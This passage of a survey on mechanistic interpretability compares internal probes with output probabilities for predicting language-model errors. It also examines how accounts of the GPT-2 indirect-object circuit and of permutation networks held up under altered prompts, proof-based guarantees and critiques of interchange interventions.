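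They also prove that a high index limits how much further performance falls on new combinations. Computing the index requires no labels for those combinations. However, some of the designs they compared have modularity built in, and a developer cannot use a correlation across designs to predict which individual questions one model will get wrong.

### Combinations the model has not yet processed

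Confidence and loading both require the altered question itself, because the model has to process it first. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict errors from the parts of a question alone. To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they record its activations for "author of *1984*" and for "birth year of George Orwell". If the two activations point in similar directions, they may interfere when the model needs both. For two parts with directions a and b, the researchers' measure reduces to:

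interference = |cos(a, b)| / 2

The value is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart. The test included only questions whose parts the model could answer separately, so missing facts could not explain the errors.

In Llama-3.2-3B, groups of two-step questions with more interference had lower accuracy (correlation −0.855). Averaging over groups removes much of the noise, so prediction for a single question is weaker than this figure suggests. The same approach helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, using the English version of each fact and general text in that language, without a translation of the question. Chinese was an exception in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

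Lu and colleagues compared their ranking with random selection and with the overall failure rate, both much easier to beat than the model's confidence. But confidence can be measured only after someone has written the question and run the model on it, so their method could help a developer decide which questions to write or translate first. The method still requires some testing, because the researchers used a tenth of their data as a validation set to choose the layer.

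### Output probabilities can reveal more than the answer

Comparing internal analysis with behavior can be unfair if behavior is measured only by the model's final answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, which might suggest that the model had information that only internal analysis could reveal.

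Most of that knowledge was also in the output scores. The researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes":

margin = score("yes") − score("no")

The margin was always positive, so the model always answered yes, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the margin's AUC was 0.980, and the probe's was only 0.008 higher.

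The probe had a larger advantage on a task that required the model to track an ant's position over two or three moves, where the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. Villuri and colleagues therefore do not show that output scores always suffice, but a researcher should check output scores before crediting a probe with finding hidden knowledge.

Other models' mistakes provide another behavioral clue. *FailureScope* (2026) predicts which benchmark tasks a model will fail by using the results of the model most similar to it. Across 17 models, this gave an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. A second version, which combined several similar models, averaged 0.84 but did no better than chance for Yi-34B. The paper attributes such poor predictions to sparse benchmark data for older models. The method needs no activations, but it does require other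 models' results on the same tasks.

### Testing the altered problems directly

In these studies, the researchers mostly compared internal scores with confidence on the same input, probes or simple baselines. They seldom asked whether an internal score is more useful than a small labeled test of the new condition. For many of these tasks, such a test takes little work. If a developer checked 100 price questions with typos, the measured accuracy would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true 80%, close enough to reveal the drop from 96%. A program can generate and mark any number of sums in Italian. Huang and colleagues had to run labeled tests of this kind to select alterations that lowered accuracy.

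A labeled sample can be used to estimate how often a model fails, but not to identify which of its unlabeled answers are wrong. Internal scores and confidence can both help find those errors, which is especially useful when checking an answer takes an expert's time. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictions of correctness to decide which answers human annotators should check first.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in making such predictions. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration, and they predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions. Mathematicians wrote a symbolic solution for each problem, from which a program can generate new versions with known answers. The organizers run the model on those versions to check the prediction.

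Before the competition, Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on its activations predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier that used signals of confidence during the model's written reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied by about 8 to 10 points across the test splits, so the classifier's advantage over the probe is tentative. The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities as well as activations, so an entry could win without analyzing the model's internals. Submissions closed on October 25, 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, and the workshop is scheduled for December 11.

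## When the account of a circuit was wrong or incomplete

Counterfactual simulation starts from a proposed mechanism, so a wrong or incomplete proposal can lead to wrong predictions. This happened with one of the most closely studied circuits in a language model.

### Removing the repeated name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Grammarians call Mary the indirect object, and researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They attributed a three-step algorithm to it:

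1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

In the circuit, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. *Inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence, where *name movers* copy a name to the output. The inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John.

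The algorithm works for any pair of names, but it should fail if Mary's name is repeated too, because step 2 would remove both names and leave nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. In another version they added a second sentence about Mary, so her name appeared three times. A circuit that removes the most repeated name would then answer "John".

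They gave the model 200 prompts of each kind and measured the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The last column shows results for new circuits they found for the altered prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

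A difference of 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1 in favor of Mary, so the model did not fail. An analyst who used the three-step algorithm to predict failures would have been wrong, and could have found the mistake by running the model on a few such prompts. The algorithm was still partly informative, since the model's preference for Mary weakened each time her name was repeated.

More strangely, the original circuit beat the full model on the altered prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. To run a circuit by itself, they replace everything outside it with average activations. In the original prompts only John's name was repeated, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The test therefore removes the evidence that Mary was repeated, and the circuit can suppress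 only John. Ablation also improved the nesting rule in some bracket models, but on the altered name prompts the experimenters' choice of connections had in effect determined the answer.

In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Two others still attend mostly to "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right. The new circuits use the same 26 heads, with ten more connections for each repetition of Mary's name, and they recover about 77% of the model's preference. The list of heads therefore applied to the new prompts better than the algorithm researchers had attributed to them. Nobody has fully explained what determines which repeated name the model suppresses, although the model does better when Mary is named first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

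### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the ordinary prompts, where the three-step algorithm should always work. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found 884 errors in 100,000 prompts and checked whether circuits for the task make the same errors. The table compares the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand with three found by automated methods. Activations outside each circuit are again replaced with averages.

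| Circuit | Same answer as the model when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so guessing at random would match half the model's errors. The circuits matched fewer because they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. This problem barely affects the standard measure of faithfulness, which averages over all the prompts, because the model errs on fewer than 1% of them. By that measure, the circuit found by hand recovers 95.6% of the model's average preference for the right name.

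The rarity of errors does not seem to fully explain the gap, which also appeared in Gemma-2 on a set of science questions where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections kept 80.3% of its right choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tests with science questions but remained for all the indirect-object circuits. One circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors almost as often as correct answers, but it kept only 69.4% of the correct answers and 65.6% of the errors.

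To find the missing causes of error, the researchers then added attention heads back to the hand-found circuit at 63 combinations of head and position. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same size reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Pushing the circuit's scores toward the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

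Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object being given. If the sentence ended with "gave a bone to", for instance, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from "bone" with what those heads would have read from "snack". Such replacements restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors. Most of these corrections disappeared when the researchers held the inhibition heads fixed, so information about the object evidently interferes with the suppression of the repeated name. The researchers do not know which property of the object matters.

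The three-step algorithm could not have predicted these mistakes because it uses only names. Components outside the circuit help cause the mistakes, and an analyst who keeps only what a model needs for right answers is likely to discard those components. All three automated methods in the table aimed to match the model's full output probabilities, but this did not solve the problem.

### Ranking errors with a smaller circuit

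In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) changed the model to make its circuits smaller. The method removes the least important connections, trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections, and repeats. It undoes any cut that lowers accuracy too much. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models.

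One test measured how well the small, condensed circuits could distinguish inputs the original model got wrong from those it got right. It used the circuit's *margin*, its score for the right answer minus its score for the alternative. The median AUROC was 0.894 for the condensed circuits and 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unchanged models. The condensed circuits did better in 10 of 11 comparisons, which covered subject–verb agreement and the continuation of repeated sequences. The indirect-object task had too few errors to include.

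The original model's margin would have scored a perfect 1, because an error is by definition a case where the right answer scores below the alternative. Calculating the margin also requires knowing the right answer. The test therefore measures how much of the model's behavior a small circuit reproduces, and gives no reason to predict errors from the circuit rather than the output. The unchanged models' circuits also reached a median of 0.981 when they could be as large as necessary, although in at least two cases the circuit was the entire model.

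### Two accounts of permutation networks

Researchers may disagree about a network's mechanism even when it answers every possible input correctly, as the debate over Clock and Pizza showed. A similar dispute arose over small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a *group* and often call the operation multiplication. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 are another group.

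Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent each reordering x as a matrix ρ(x), multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and compare the product with each candidate answer z:

score(z) = trace of ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when z is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. The Clock's score, cos(w(a+b−c)), follows the same pattern, using rotation matrices.

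In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) described the same kind of network differently. In their account, each neuron is associated with a *coset*, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined reordering belongs to that coset. Otherwise the neuron can become active, and then favors the answers outside the coset. With enough neurons, only the right answer is left.

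Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the neurons in all the networks they examined fit both the matrix account and the coset account. Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how they multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers because a neuron's inputs nearly cancel on too many other pairs.

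### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a test that can expose such gaps. They write a program that takes a network's weights, uses an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

guaranteed accuracy ≤ true accuracy

The program can always get the exact figure by running the network on every input. If the explanation captures a real regularity, the program can cover many inputs in one step and use much less computation. With a pure lookup table, it has to check every entry, because any entry could be wrong whatever the others contain. The researchers therefore judge an explanation by how high the guarantee is and how much computation is needed to prove it.

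They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. In these networks, an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The researchers turned this explanation into proofs that relied on it to different degrees:

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
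|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern within each path | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third gives a weaker guarantee because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained deviations in several parts of a network can together make the guarantee useless, even if they are harmless in practice. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, notes that researchers can apply the method no matter how they found the explanation, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

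Wu and colleagues applied the test to the permutation networks and offered a new account of their own. They found that the neurons form sets, each based on a few vectors that the matrices only swap with one another. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, with a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Once the neurons' contributions are added up, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on the question. If an ideal network of this kind answers one question correctly, it must answer them all correctly, so a single run is enough to check it.

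The proof then has to bound how far the real network can depart from the ideal one. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network. If the departures can reduce that lead by at most 6 points, the real network must also be right. If the bound is 12 points, the question does not count toward the guarantee, even if the real network answers it correctly.

The researchers trained 100 networks, and checking every input confirmed that they were essentially perfect.

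| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. For 45 networks the guarantee was at least 95%. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network lacked some of the 25 pairs or did not use a consistent direction across them. The 55 networks without such irregularities had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The researchers learned from the proof attempts that they did not understand about half of the networks, even though all of them had the same perfect score.

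The new account reconciles the earlier ones, because any neuron weights that fit both descriptions must come from vectors of this kind. It also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. A full set requires 25 neurons for the first type and 100 for the second.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgment and someone might write a better proof from it. But the earlier evidence for the account was also weak. Stander and colleagues had tested it by intervening on the networks, and the results could have counted against it. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, the results also seemed to support the account.

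Saving a second and a half has no practical value for a network this small, but the advantage grows with the size of the task. The time to check every input rises with the cube of the number of group elements, while the time for the new proof rises with the square. With either method, the guarantee covers only the specified inputs.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Many claims about mechanisms rest on interchange interventions like those of Huang and colleagues. To swap a variable between two prompts, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and they usually train one to make the swaps succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some reversible mapping matches the two perfectly. Their main assumptions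 are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

Informally, the argument is that if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then look up the algorithm's output after a swap and supply an activation that makes the network produce that output. In that case, the mapping itself is the lookup table, and the match is no evidence of how the network works.

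Sutter and colleagues learned mappings between language models' activations and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, which notes the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible mapping, swapping the mapped activations between inputs gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. With a linear mapping, the match became good only as the model learned the task.

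A held-out test can expose a lookup table in the mapping, just as it can in a network. In another experiment in the same paper, the swaps mostly failed when the test prompts used different names from those used to train the mapping. The held-out items have to be different enough, though, because the mappings did work on new prompts with familiar names. Allowing only linear mappings is a weaker response to the problem, because it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they do not always do so.

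Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, far too many systems qualify. They answer that the mapping must preserve causes and effects, so that interventions on the system correspond to interventions on the computation. That still leaves open which mappings to allow, and they argue that the most useful approach to this question is through generalization and prediction.

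Linear mappings are not entirely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how one can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose the first direction records the subject's gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") but has no effect on the verb. The second controls the verb and has the value −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". A researcher who swaps only the component along the diagonal between them, from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, gets:

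(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to decide between singular and plural. The researchers found such spurious features in trained models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for an account to be correct.

The same doubt applies to the directions that Huang and colleagues found, but their evidence is stronger than a successful swap. They fitted the directions on familiar prompts and then used them to predict errors on altered ones. A mapping that merely exploited the familiar prompts would have been unlikely to predict those errors, although the result does not prove that the two-check account of the price task is right.

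Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then compare the variants' activations. If activations are no more alike among variants of one network than between the two networks, they treat the mechanisms as equivalent. In a trial, the method distinguished six hand-written algorithms for recognizing permutations.

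On the indirect-object task, the similarity score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier evidence that the two families use different circuits, so an account of GPT-2 small may not hold for a Pythia model that gives the same answers. The method relies on circuit analysis to decide which components are safe to change. If that analysis overlooks heads that cause errors, as it did in GPT-2 small, two networks could pass as equivalent but make different mistakes.
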